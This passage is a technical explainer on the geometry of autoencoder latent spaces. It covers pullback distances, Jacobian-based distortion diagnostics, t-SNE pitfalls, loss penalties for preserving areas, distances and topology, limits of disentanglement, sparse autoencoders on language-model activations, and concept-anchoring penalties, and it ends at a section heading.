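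Changing the latent space by *h* doesn't change these lengths. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved that if two trained models describe the data equally and their decoders produce the same surface, their geodesic distances are identical. The proof also requires that no two latent points decode to the same output, which an ordinary VAE doesn't guarantee. They then trained 30 models on images of three handwritten digits and compared the same 100 pairs of images in all of them. Geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line latent distances did, and the same was true of VAEs trained on photographs of faces. In Detlefsen and colleagues' protein experiment, the typical standard deviation was 0.23 for straight-line distances and 0.11 for geodesic distances. Some variation presumably remained because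 retrained decoders never produce quite the same surface.

Pullback distances depend on the distance chosen in the original space, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out. If that distance compares images pixel by pixel, it may match human judgements of similarity poorly, and so may the pullback distance. The decoder's surface can also be wrong between the data points, because infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite set of points. Syrota and colleagues therefore trained eight decoders per model and counted paths as longer where the decoders' outputs differ. Each geodesic also needs its own search, which makes the method slow for large datasets.

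What a pullback distance is compared with also matters. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on activation vectors from language models. For 500 random pairs of vectors per dataset, they divided the pullback distance by the straight-line distance between the latent positions. Many ratios were far above 1, and they concluded that activation spaces are curved. But this ratio can differ from 1 even when the data are flat. On the stretched line, where the data are straight, it is 1 below position 5 and 1/9 above it. The ratio also depends on the data's units. A VAE's penalty pushes the latent vectors towards a spread of about 1, so flat data with a spread of 5 would give ratios of around 5. The activation spaces may well be curved, but these ratios don't establish it. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the two decoded vectors would be better, since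 that ratio is 1 for a flat surface whatever *h* is.

### Two ways to see the distortion

Nazari and colleagues tested autoencoders on a dataset with a familiar shape, the Earth's land surface. They drew 100,000 random points from it, leaving out Antarctica, and gave each point's three coordinates to an autoencoder with two latent units. The continents were recognisable in the latent space, but North America and South America each looked larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. In reality, Eurasia and Africa together are more than three times the size of North America and nearly five times the size of South America. The reconstruction loss did not reveal this distortion. It was half that of a second autoencoder, which was trained with an extra loss term against uneven stretching and showed the relative sizes much better.

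They propose two diagnostics, both based on *J*ᵀ*J*. One is a heat map of its determinant, which they call the *generalised Jacobian determinant*. The square root of this number is the factor by which the decoder multiplies a small area. To make the heat map:

1. Encode the data and plot the latent vectors.
2. At each dot, compute *J* by automatic differentiation, which standard neural-network software provides, and then the determinant of *J*ᵀ*J*.
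3. Colour each dot by the logarithm of the determinant relative to the average, and cap the most extreme values so that a few dots don't use up the whole colour scale.

The decoder expands the map where the determinant is high, so the data there occupy more space than they appear to in the plot, while data in areas with a low determinant occupy less. If two islands have the same area on the page but the area factor is 3 on one and 1 on the other, the first covers three times as much of the decoded surface. On the Earth map, the crowded region containing Europe, Russia and Africa has a high determinant, so these places are larger than they look.

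*Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) had already plotted this kind of magnification as shading across the whole background. Nazari and colleagues colour only the dots, because the distortion matters most where there is data.

A determinant can't show stretching that depends on direction. If the decoder triples lengths from left to right and cuts them to a third from top to bottom, areas don't change and the heat map looks normal. *Indicatrices* are small shapes, drawn at regular intervals across the map, that show this stretching by marking how far one must move in each direction to cover one unit of distance after decoding. To draw one, take arrows of length 1 pointing in many directions from a position, divide each arrow by its decoded length, √(*v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*), and join the tips to form an ellipse. For the decoder that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *b*/9, 0), the ellipse extends 1 unit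 from its center along *a* and 9 along *b*.

A large indicatrix therefore marks a place that is too large on the map, and an elongated one points in the direction the map is stretched. Only relative sizes are meaningful, because Nazari and colleagues rescale all the shapes together to stop them overlapping. On the plain autoencoder's Earth map, the indicatrices are smaller over Europe than over North America, and most are elongated towards Europe.

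The same diagnostics revealed distortion in the plain autoencoder's map of MNIST's handwritten digits. The digit 2 seemed to take up about as much room as all the others together, but the heat map showed that the decoder shrinks this region and greatly expands the crowded part. Nazari and colleagues traced the pattern to training, which begins with the network placing every image close to the origin. Some digits then spread outwards while others stay behind, producing a star shape that carries little information about the digits.

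They also measured how elongated the indicatrices were, using the ratio of the larger eigenvalue of *J*ᵀ*J* to the smaller. The ratio is 1 for a circle and 100 for an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. On MNIST it averaged 100 for the plain autoencoder, with a standard deviation of 900, so a few extreme places probably dominate the average. It averaged 3.6 for an autoencoder trained with UMAP's loss on its latent vectors. That autoencoder's heat map showed that the edges of the clusters were too contracted, and its indicatrices showed that the decoder shrank the white space between the clusters, both signs that the map exaggerated the gaps.

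But uniform colours and round indicatrices don't guarantee a good map. PCA has both everywhere, yet its map of the Earth puts New Zealand on top of Italy. The diagnostics describe the decoder's surface but don't measure how far the data lie from it, so researchers also need to check the reconstruction loss. The diagnostics also describe only the area around each point. A flat map of a globe has to cut it somewhere, and two neighbouring places on either side of the cut can both have normal indicatrices but lie at opposite edges of the map.

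### New points, and the effect of a VAE's prior

An autoencoder's encoder is a fixed function, so it can place a new input on the map without moving the old ones. t-SNE has no such function, so placing each new point requires another optimisation, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

A researcher can also use the decoder to examine the space between the dots. Decoding a position in the gap between two groups of images may produce a plausible intermediate image or a meaningless blur. A plausible image doesn't prove that such inputs exist, since the decoder returns something for every position.

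In a VAE, the training penalty pulls the latent vectors towards a bell curve called the *prior*. This pushes groups together and fills the gaps between them, so VAE maps tend to look like one dense, round cloud. A round cloud is therefore not evidence that the data are continuous. *Differentiable VQ-VAE's for Robust White Matter Streamline Encodings* (2023) found that a VAE mixed different bundles of brain fibres more than an autoencoder with a different kind of latent space, and attributed this to the prior.

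The prior also affects what a regular grid of decoded examples looks like. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows a 5 × 5 grid decoded from evenly spaced positions in the latent space of a VAE trained on handwritten digits, and much of the grid is nearly identical. The repetition came from the choice of positions, because even spacing doesn't match a bell-curve prior, which puts most points near the centre. It doesn't show that the digits lack variety.

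The prior doesn't remove the freedom to choose *h*. Suppose we rotate every point of a two-dimensional bell curve about its centre, by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre. The distribution stays exactly the same, but straight lines through the centre become spirals and many distances between points change.

A VAE does offer a check on local stretching that takes little computation. Its encoder gives each latent coordinate a noise level, σ, for every input. Where the decoder is steep, noise distorts the reconstruction more, so training makes σ smaller. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) derives that, in a well-trained VAE, the decoder's slope along a coordinate is √(β/2)/σ, where β is the weight of the prior's penalty. If σ is 0.1 for one input and 0.3 for another, the same small step along that coordinate moves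 the decoder's output three times as far at the first input.

### Plotting a latent space with t-SNE

Many autoencoders have far more than two latent units, so researchers often use t-SNE to plot the latent vectors. This adds t-SNE's distortions to the autoencoder's, since a point's neighbours in latent space may already differ from its neighbours in the data.

If the autoencoder enlarges a whole region equally in all directions, t-SNE widens its bell curves to match and the affinities there stay the same. But stretching in one direction can change which neighbours are closest. Suppose a point has one neighbour 1 unit to its right and another half a unit above it. If the encoder stretches the vertical direction ninefold, the neighbour above is now 4.5 units away, and t-SNE gives the one on the right a much higher affinity.

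In *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025) compared neighbours by latent distance and by pullback distance in an ordinary VAE with two latent units, trained on 1,000 simulated cells. Only about two of each cell's three nearest latent neighbours were also among its three nearest by pullback distance. A t-SNE map that preserved every latent neighbour would still get about a third of them wrong by pullback distance.

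A t-SNE map can show clear islands even when the latent space as a whole is poorly organised. *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) describes a VAE with 128 latent units, trained on handwritten digits. t-SNE showed ten clusters, and a classifier based on nearest latent neighbours identified the digit 95% of the time, so the clusters reflected real information. Yet the decoder produced meaningless images from latent vectors sampled from the prior. This problem wasn't visible on the t-SNE map, which shows only where the data are.

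Comparing several autoencoders through their t-SNE maps is even riskier. Because t-SNE discards absolute scale, the range of a map's axes can't measure how far latent vectors moved. Yet *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (2024), which plotted clean and noisy images from three types of autoencoder, cites the small range of the VAE's t-SNE coordinates as a sign that noise barely moved its latent vectors. The paper's other analyses are better evidence for that conclusion.

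In the study of brain fibres, researchers used a more direct test. They added noise to latent vectors and looked at how much the decoded fibres changed. This works well within one model, but comparisons between models need care, since a model can appear robust just because its latent space is large. On the stretched line, for example, noise of size 1 changes the output by 1 at position 3 but by only 1/9 at position 30.

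t-SNE can also use better distances. In *Visualizing Riemannian data with Rie-SNE*, Bergsson and Hauberg (2022) adapted it to use geodesic distances, which could in principle come from a decoder. They tested it on data with a known geometry, such as images scaled to lie on a sphere, rather than on latent spaces. A flat picture of a curved surface would still be distorted, as Gauss proved.

If the aim is a picture, an autoencoder with two latent units avoids the second reduction and allows both of Nazari and colleagues' diagnostics. But Detlefsen and colleagues failed to train two-dimensional versions of their protein sequence models and had to use t-SNE or PCA. In that case, it is best not to base the analysis on the map. *Patch-based Querying Identifies Structures of Interest in Electron Microscopy* (2026) uses t-SNE only to view its 32-dimensional latent space, and searches for similar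 image patches with the encoder's own vectors. The latent space can still be stretched, so the matches need checking against the images.

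## Adding loss terms that make an autoencoder keep distances, areas or connections

Reconstruction loss leaves an autoencoder free to stretch its latent space, and researchers can take away some of that freedom by adding a penalty. Training then minimises

Total loss = reconstruction loss + *w* × penalty

where the penalty is lowest when the latent space has the chosen property, and the weight *w* sets how much reconstruction accuracy training will trade for it. The penalties below concern areas, distances, connections between points, or agreement with a map that another method has drawn.

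### Choosing the weight

The right weight for an added loss term depends on the scale of the data. If we multiply every coordinate of the data by 10, the reconstruction loss grows a hundredfold, because it is a squared distance. A penalty on relative areas stays the same, so at the same weight it counts for a hundredth as much relative to the reconstruction loss. Published weights therefore transfer badly to other datasets. *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) used weights from 0.01 to 5 for the same distance penalty on four datasets.

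Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Topological Autoencoders*, tried 20 combinations of settings per dataset, with weights on the added loss term between 0.1 and 3. They kept the combination for which the density of points in latent space best matched the density in the data, measured on held-out data. This is reasonable, but the density score is no longer an independent test of the map because it was used to choose the settings.

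A simpler approach is to train once without the penalty, then with a series of penalty weights, each about three times the last, and plot the penalty and the reconstruction loss on held-out inputs. At a good weight, the penalty has dropped a lot and the reconstruction loss has barely risen. Each weight needs a few random seeds, since runs with the same weight can differ more than runs with neighbouring weights.

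### Areas

Nazari and colleagues penalise uneven areas. At every dot in a batch they compute the determinant of *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* is the decoder's table of slopes, and the penalty is

Variance of log det(*J*ᵀ*J*)

For the stretched line from the last section, the decoder's slope is 1 for half of the points and 1/9 for the other half, so *J*ᵀ*J* is 1 for the first half and 1/81 for the second. The logarithms are 0 and −4.39, each 2.197 away from their average, so the variance is 2.197², or about 4.83. If the slope were the same everywhere, the penalty would be 0.

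Because of the logarithm, enlarging the whole map has no effect on the penalty. Without it, the variance on the stretched line would be 0.24, and making the map ten times larger would cut this to 0.000024 without changing the map's proportions.

Like the heat map of determinants, the penalty doesn't detect stretching that depends on direction, so a decoder that triples widths and cuts heights to a third has a penalty of 0. Decoders trained with the penalty don't seem to stretch this way much, though. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average ratio of the two eigenvalues of *J*ᵀ*J* from 100 to 2.5.

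Nazari and colleagues gave the added loss term a weight of 0.1. On two image datasets and three single-cell datasets, the reconstruction loss was at most about 3% higher than the plain autoencoder's. On the Earth data, it was twice the plain autoencoder's. Exact equal-area maps of a globe exist once it has been cut open, so the globe's curvature doesn't fully explain the higher loss. A small network may not be able to represent such a map, or training may not find it.

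The penalty can help reveal errors in the data. In one of the single-cell datasets, the regularised autoencoder's map of blood cells contained suspiciously regular structures, which turned out to come from an error in preparing the data. These structures were almost invisible in the maps from PCA, UMAP and a plain autoencoder.

### Distances

Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, ask for more, namely that the decoder leave every small length unchanged. Their penalty is the average of

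(‖*Ju*‖ − 1)²

over random latent positions and random directions *u* of length 1. If *Ju* has length 1 in every direction, *J*ᵀ*J* is the identity matrix and the decoder is an isometry. Each training step needs only one random direction per position, which is much cheaper than computing all of *J*.

This removes nearly all the freedom described in the last section. Two isometric decoders that produce the same surface can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, so if retraining finds the same surface, it should give the same map apart from such a change.

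A similar loss term encourages the encoder to send each input to the latent position of the nearest point on the decoder's surface, so noise at right angles to the surface has little effect on the map.

Gropp and colleagues tested the method on points from three surfaces in three dimensions. They laid a grid over the latent space, decoded it, and divided each decoded edge length by the original one. After they had scaled the average ratio to 1, its standard deviation was:

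| Surface | Isometric autoencoder | Contractive autoencoder | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| S shape | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.85 |
| Rolled-up sheet | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Sphere with an opening | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.29 |

(A contractive autoencoder has an older penalty, which makes the encoder insensitive to small changes in its input.)

Requiring an exact isometry also fixes the size of the map, although most readers need only the proportions to be right. If the decoder's slope on our line were 1/9 everywhere, every proportion would be right, but the penalty would be (1/9 − 1)², or 0.79. In a VAE, the requirement can also conflict with the prior, which pulls the codes towards a fixed spread whatever the scale of the data.

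Lee and three co-authors therefore proposed a *relaxed distortion measure* in 2022, which allows one common scale. It is the average over the dots of

Σᵢ (1 − λᵢ / λ̄)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *J*ᵀ*J* at a dot and λ̄ is the average eigenvalue over the whole map. The measure is 0 for any scaled isometry, including the line with slope 1/9 everywhere, and 0.95 for the line with two slopes. For the decoder that triples widths and cuts heights to a third it is 1.90, although the area penalty is 0.

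Recent papers use both versions. *LEGO* (2026) uses the scaled version to design humanoid robots. A search program picks positions in a two-dimensional latent space and decodes them into candidate designs. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) fixes the scale at 1.

### Connections

Suppose we link every pair of points closer than some threshold, and slowly raise the threshold. At first each point is on its own. Then pieces join up until only one is left. The links that joined two pieces form the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points.

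Moor and colleagues build one such tree from the original vectors in a batch and another from their latent vectors. For every link in each tree, they compare its length in the original space with its length in latent space. The penalty is half the sum of the squared differences.

The penalty needs both trees. If points A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the data's tree consists of the links AB and BC. A bad map could put the points at 0, 1 and −1. AB and BC would keep their lengths of 1 and 2, so the data's tree would add nothing to the penalty. But the map's own tree includes the link AC, which has length 1 on the map and 3 in the data, and this adds ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2 to the penalty.

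A batch of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, but each tree has only 99 links, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain most distances. It doesn't preserve areas either. Nazari and colleagues found that the crowded middle of a topological autoencoder's map was too small.

The best-known test used ten spheres inside a much larger one, in 101 dimensions, with half the points on the outer sphere. The topological autoencoder drew the ten smaller spheres inside the outer one. t-SNE split the outer sphere open and scattered its points around the others, yet it scored slightly higher on trustworthiness (0.68 compared with 0.66).

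Some arithmetic suggests why a penalty on connections was able to show here that one sphere encloses others. The outer sphere has a radius of 25, so in 101 dimensions two random points on it are about 25√2, or 35, apart. A point on the outer sphere is only about 27 from a point on an inner one. In a small batch, the data's tree therefore mostly links outer points to inner ones, which sets how far out the outer points' dots should be. If two outer dots came close together on the map, the map's tree would link them and the penalty would push them apart, so the outer dots end up spread around the inner ones. This argument would fail in three dimensions, where densely sampled outer points would be one another's nearest neighbours.

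Reconstruction loss was 18% higher than a plain autoencoder's on images of clothing, 6% higher on the spheres, 1% higher on MNIST and no higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

A tree contains no loops, so a penalty that compares trees can be 0 even when the autoencoder has broken a ring, such as the ring of weekdays. The tree of seven points on a ring has six links and leaves out the one that would close the ring. If an autoencoder cuts the ring at that link and lays the points out in a straight line with the same spacing, the tree of the original points matches the tree of the line and the penalty is 0.

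Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025), in *Topological Autoencoders++*, proved that a penalty of 0 guarantees that the same pieces join at the same distances in both spaces. They also showed that extending the formula to loops in the obvious way gives no such guarantee. Their own loop penalty discourages changes of length in the triangles that fill each loop. Even so, some sets of loops can't be drawn on a flat map without crossings, such as those formed by data lying along the ten lines that connect five points to one another.

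### Borrowed maps

Another option is to copy the layout of a method that people already use. *Parametric UMAP* trains the encoder with UMAP's own loss and can add a decoder with the usual reconstruction loss. *Geometry-regularised autoencoders*, which Duque and colleagues published in 2022, start from a finished map. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, write this kind of penalty as the average of

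‖*E*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *E*(*x*) is the encoder's position for input *x* and *z* is its position on the borrowed map.

The result is a familiar kind of map with the advantages of an autoencoder and the faults of whatever it copies. If UMAP has split a continuous cloud into islands, an autoencoder with a penalty of 0 has reproduced those islands. The exaggerated gaps on the map from Nazari and colleagues' UMAP autoencoder are another copied fault.

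A good reconstruction doesn't make the gaps more believable. The UMAP autoencoder had a lower reconstruction loss on MNIST than the plain one (0.0335 versus 0.0356), but it had also trained for the equivalent of about 2,600 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the plain one.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Nazari and colleagues ranked seven methods on their five real datasets, using three measures of local structure and three of global structure. The times are for training on MNIST:

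| Method | Average rank (1 is best) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with area penalty | 2.9 | 39 |
| Topological autoencoder | 3.4 | 82 |
| UMAP autoencoder | 3.6 | 108 |
| UMAP | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| PCA | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| t-SNE | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Plain autoencoder | 5.2 | 24 |

The area penalty does best on average because it does fairly well on every measure, although the UMAP autoencoder kept neighbours better and PCA better preserved the order of distances. The averages also depend on the network. When Nazari and colleagues switched to a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the plain autoencoder kept slightly more neighbours on MNIST than the one with the area penalty (19.5% compared with 18.9%).

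Zhan and colleagues got a very different result when they compared ten autoencoders, mostly on data with a known shape, after searching for good settings for each. The area penalty had an average rank of 9.0 for keeping neighbours, where 1 is best, which was worse than the plain autoencoder's 7.8. The scaled isometry penalty averaged 7.2 and the topological penalty 3.8. Their own method ranked best, with an average of 1.8.

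The area and isometry penalties are computed from the decoder around one position at a time, so they don't directly stop the encoder from folding the map, which puts two distant parts of the data in the same region. Reconstruction loss should discourage folding, because the decoder can't return two different outputs from one position, but training can get stuck in a folded layout. On a rolled-up sheet with a strip cut out of it, both penalties produced folded maps. The topological autoencoder unrolled the sheet but distorted it near the hole.

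Zhan and colleagues add a term that penalises the encoder when two points that are far apart along the data's surface have a latent distance below a set fraction of the original. They also relax the isometry, so that the decoder may multiply lengths by anything between 1/κ and κ. With κ = 3, one part of the map can be drawn at nine times the scale of another. The method also needs the distances between all pairs of points, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

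The area penalty and Zhan and colleagues' method each ranked first in the paper that introduced it, so neither ranking is enough to decide which penalty to use on a new dataset. Scoring a few penalties on that dataset is safer.

### Combining penalties

A tree penalty doesn't account for local stretching and an isometry penalty can allow folds, so it makes sense to use both. Wang and Zhou combined them and added a layer that first moves noisy points towards an estimate of the surface they came from.

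The combined method preserved distances well on points from a three-dimensional model of a mammoth. The rank correlation between distances in the data and on the map was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a topological autoencoder and 0.76 for a plain one, although t-SNE kept many more neighbours. On a version of the nested spheres, the combined method again separated the outer sphere from the inner ones, but its rank correlation was −0.02, compared with 0.28 for the plain autoencoder, and it kept fewer neighbours than the plain autoencoder did.

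Wang and Zhou tested the separate parts of their method, and the results suggest that the cleaning layer helps. However, they compared some maps with the cleaned points and others with the original noisy points, and cleaned points are probably easier to match. They also acknowledge that the layer changes the data and may make training unstable.

### Curved surfaces cannot be flattened

Every point on a globe's equator is the same distance *r* from the North Pole, measured along the surface, and the equator's length is 4*r*. On a flat page, a circle of radius *r* has length 2π*r*, or about 6.28*r*. A map that shows every distance from the pole correctly must therefore draw the equator 57% too long.

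Gauss proved that bending a smooth surface without stretching it never changes its intrinsic curvature, which is zero for a flat sheet. Lee points out that if an autoencoder's decoder is a scaled isometry, the surface it produces must therefore have zero intrinsic curvature too. A cylinder, a cone or a rolled-up sheet meets this condition, but no part of a sphere does. If the data lie on a sphere, raising the weight of an isometry penalty can reduce distortion on the map only by making the surface fit the data less well.

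Adding latent dimensions can help reduce distortion. A sphere fits into three latent dimensions without any distortion, but the plot is then no longer flat. The number of dimensions needed can grow quickly for higher-dimensional surfaces. Zhan and colleagues cite a theorem by John Nash under which it takes at least 55 latent dimensions to guarantee an exact isometry for every ten-dimensional surface. Their looser condition needs at most 20, for some value of κ.

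Gropp and colleagues cite a theorem about isometric surfaces that aren't smooth. With ever finer wrinkles, these surfaces can come as close as we like to a shape such as part of a sphere, much as one can crumple paper around a ball. They conclude that the penalty doesn't limit what a decoder can represent. But distances along the wrinkles are not distances on the sphere, so the wrinkles wouldn't make the map any more accurate.

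### The decoder's surface and the data

The wrinkles are an extreme case of a general problem. The area and isometry penalties compare the latent space with the decoder's surface, and the data affect that surface mainly through the reconstruction loss. A penalty of 0 is therefore no evidence about distances in the data unless the surface fits the data.

PCA, for example, scores perfectly on both penalties for any dataset. Suppose the data cover the northern half of a globe with a radius of 1, and the decoder's surface is the flat disc bounded by the equator. A point on the equator and the point 10 degrees due north of it are 0.17 apart along the globe, but only 0.015 apart on the disc, less than a tenth of that distance. Here the problem shows up in the reconstruction loss, because the disc is far from most of the data.

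The surface can also overfit the training points. If two inputs are 1 apart and the decoder's surface makes a detour of length 3 between them, a perfect isometry places them 3 apart on the map, and both losses are still 0 on the training data. The detour would be detectable from held-out inputs that fall between the two, if there are any.

Lee describes two penalties on the surface itself. One penalises errors when a simple local approximation of the decoder reconstructs each point and its neighbours, which discourages detours between them. The other penalises curvature, which favours a smoother surface. This helps with noisy data but can smooth away real bends.

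The topological penalty avoids part of the problem because it compares latent distances directly with distances between the original vectors. But it normally uses straight-line distances, so if the layers of a rolled-up sheet nearly touch, the tree built from the data can link one layer to the next. For any penalty, the final check is to compare latent distances with the original ones for inputs not used in training.

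## Adding loss terms for sparsity or for chosen concepts

The penalties in the last section preserve geometry, but they don't determine what any latent direction means. An isometric latent space stays isometric when rotated, so its axes are arbitrary. A researcher who wants one coordinate to stand for size or redness needs a penalty that treats some directions differently from others.

### Disentanglement

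Suppose a set of images shows a shape that varies only in size and horizontal position. In a *disentangled* latent space, a change in size moves one coordinate and a change in position moves another. The β-VAE, from 2017, was an early attempt to achieve this without labels. It is a VAE with an adjustable weight, β, on the penalty that pulls latent vectors towards the prior. The usual prior has independent coordinates, so a larger β should make the latent coordinates independent too. Researchers hoped that each coordinate would then follow one cause of variation.

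But independence doesn't single out the right coordinates. Let *a* be the size and *b* the position, each following its own standard bell curve. Then

(*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2

are also independent and also follow standard bell curves, because we have only rotated a round cloud. Increasing the size now changes both coordinates. If the decoder undoes the rotation, it produces the same images equally often, so nothing in the images shows which pair of coordinates is correct.

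*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new coordinate depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. Rotation alone does this only for bell curves. For other distributions, we can stretch each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. A method trained only on the images can't distinguish the two codings, so if it disentangles one, it mixes up the other. To do better than chance, it needs labels or built-in assumptions that suit the data.

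Real methods have built-in assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that they fail in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six penalty weights with 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. The seed and the penalty weight seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. They also found no evidence that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

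In most of the methods, heavier penalties made the coordinates less correlated in the noisy latent vectors that a VAE samples during training, but more correlated in the noise-free averages that people normally use as the representation. For example, suppose two coordinates always have the same noise-free value, which varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the VAE adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The noise-free values are perfectly correlated, but the noisy values have a correlation of only about 0.01. A check for independence should therefore use the same vectors as the plot.

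### Sparsity and curved structures

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a different built-in assumption, which is that only a few concepts are present in any one input. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the loss as

‖*x* − *zD*‖² + λ*R*(*z*)

where *x* is an activation vector from the model, *z* is the SAE's latent vector with any negative entries set to zero, and *D* is a table with one direction of length 1 for each feature. *R* is the sparsity penalty, and λ is its weight. *R* may be the sum of the entries of *z*, or a limit on how many can be active at once. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could halve every entry of *z* and double every direction, which would halve the sum without making *z* any sparser.

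Unlike the β-VAE's prior, a sparsity penalty favours particular axes. Suppose each input contains one of two concepts, so the latent vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees spreads each concept over both coordinates and raises the penalties from 3 and 2 to about 4.2 and 2.8. If the model combines a few separate directions at a time, a sparsity penalty can help to find them.

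A ring doesn't fit this assumption. If an SAE covers a ring of radius 1 around the origin with evenly spaced features, rebuilding a point exactly on a feature's direction takes only that feature, at strength 1. Rebuilding a point halfway between two adjacent features takes both, and their strengths add up to 1/cos(δ/2), where δ is the angle between them. This worst-case total is 1.41 with four features, 1.05 with ten, and 1.004 with 36. Four features are enough to rebuild every point on the ring, but the penalty keeps falling as the SAE adds more, each covering a shorter stretch.

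Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved structure. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features rebuilds the whole structure and serves as its coordinates. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own piece and the pieces hardly overlap. *Dilution* lies between the two, with many partly redundant features whose pieces overlap. They made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs with different limits on the number of active features. Capture was best with a limit of about four active features. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution.

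They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied known structures such as days, years, colours and temperatures. All the SAEs they analysed explained at least 85% of the variance in the activation vectors, but none of the types captured the structures compactly. Rebuilding a structure well took many more features than it had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Most SAEs represented years using some features that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* also describes one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of a single temperature curve.

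An SAE can thus have a low reconstruction loss and easily named features, yet none of the features reveals the curve. A map of the feature directions may not reveal it either. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best features for each of three structures and tested whether different measures of similarity would group them correctly. Cosine similarity, which UMAP plots of features often use, failed. The two measures that worked best were based on when features are active. One was the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly two features promote or suppress each other's activity after accounting for the other features. Strong suppression can be as informative as strong promotion, because two features that cover different pieces of the same curve are rarely active together.

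This test used only nine features, and cosine similarity doesn't always fail, since Engels and colleagues used it to find weekdays and months. But features that lie far apart on a UMAP plot may still belong to one structure. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising method to search for such groups without labels, and found several known structures and one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because features with several roles blur the pattern.

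### Sparse Concept Anchoring

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025; ICLR 2026 workshop) describes penalties that use very few labels to fix the positions of a few chosen concepts during training, while the network arranges everything else.

They tested the method on small autoencoders that take a colour as three numbers from 0 to 1, for red, green and blue, and rebuild it from four or five latent coordinates. The encoder's output is divided by its length, so every latent vector lies on a sphere of radius 1. With four coordinates, this leaves three free dimensions, just enough for the three numbers of a colour. The autoencoders hardly have to compress the colours, so they are well suited to studying how colours are arranged in the latent space, separately from compression.

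The *separation* term keeps the latent vectors from bunching together. It is the average, over all pairs in a batch, of

(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰

where *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Identical vectors contribute 1, vectors with a similarity of 0.99 contribute 0.37, and those with a similarity of 0.9 only 0.00003. The term therefore affects hardly any pairs except very close ones and those that point in almost exactly opposite directions.

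The other terms position the concepts. In the table, *v* is the direction for red, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the last two columns give each term's value at two example positions:

| Term | Formula | Applies to | At (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | At (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − *z* · *v* | Samples labelled "red" | 0.4 | 2 |
| Subspace, for coordinates 1 and 2 | Sum of the squares of the other coordinates | Samples labelled "vibrant" | 0.64 | 0 |
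| Anti-anchor, for the direction −*v* | max(0, −*z* · *v*) | All samples | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-subspace, for coordinate 1 | Square of that coordinate | All samples | 0.36 | 1 |

The anchor term pulls red to one point. The subspace term pulls vivid colours into a plane but doesn't fix their positions within it. The two repulsion terms clear space around red and need no labels because they apply to every sample. Each term has its own weight in the total loss.

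Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels noisy on purpose. Each time a colour came up in training, it received the label "red" with probability

0.08 × [*r*(1 − *g*/2 − *b*/2)]⁸

which is 8% for pure red and 0.8% for an orange of (1, 0.5, 0). This produced about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%. However, the samples came from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 190 times. Pure red would have received the label about 15 times, and similar colours received the rest. The small percentage therefore measures how rarely the label appeared, and a dataset in which every input is different might need a larger share.

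Fraser and Wielopolski varied the weights of the terms during training and couldn't find fixed weights that worked well. In the models with repulsion, the anti-subspace term was strong at first, to clear the first coordinate, and faded almost to zero by halfway through training. The anchor term became dominant at around step 200 of 1,500 and pulled red into the cleared space.

Because red's axis is known in advance, a plot of the first coordinate against any other shows how far each colour lies towards red, with no need to search for a good angle or use t-SNE. Such a plot is a linear projection, like a PCA map, and because each colour's vector has unit length, a dot's distance from the centre shows how much the plot leaves out. A dot at a distance of 0.6 has 0.36 of its squared length in the two visible coordinates and 0.64 in the hidden ones, while a dot on the rim has nothing in the hidden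 coordinates.

### What happened to red, and to cyan

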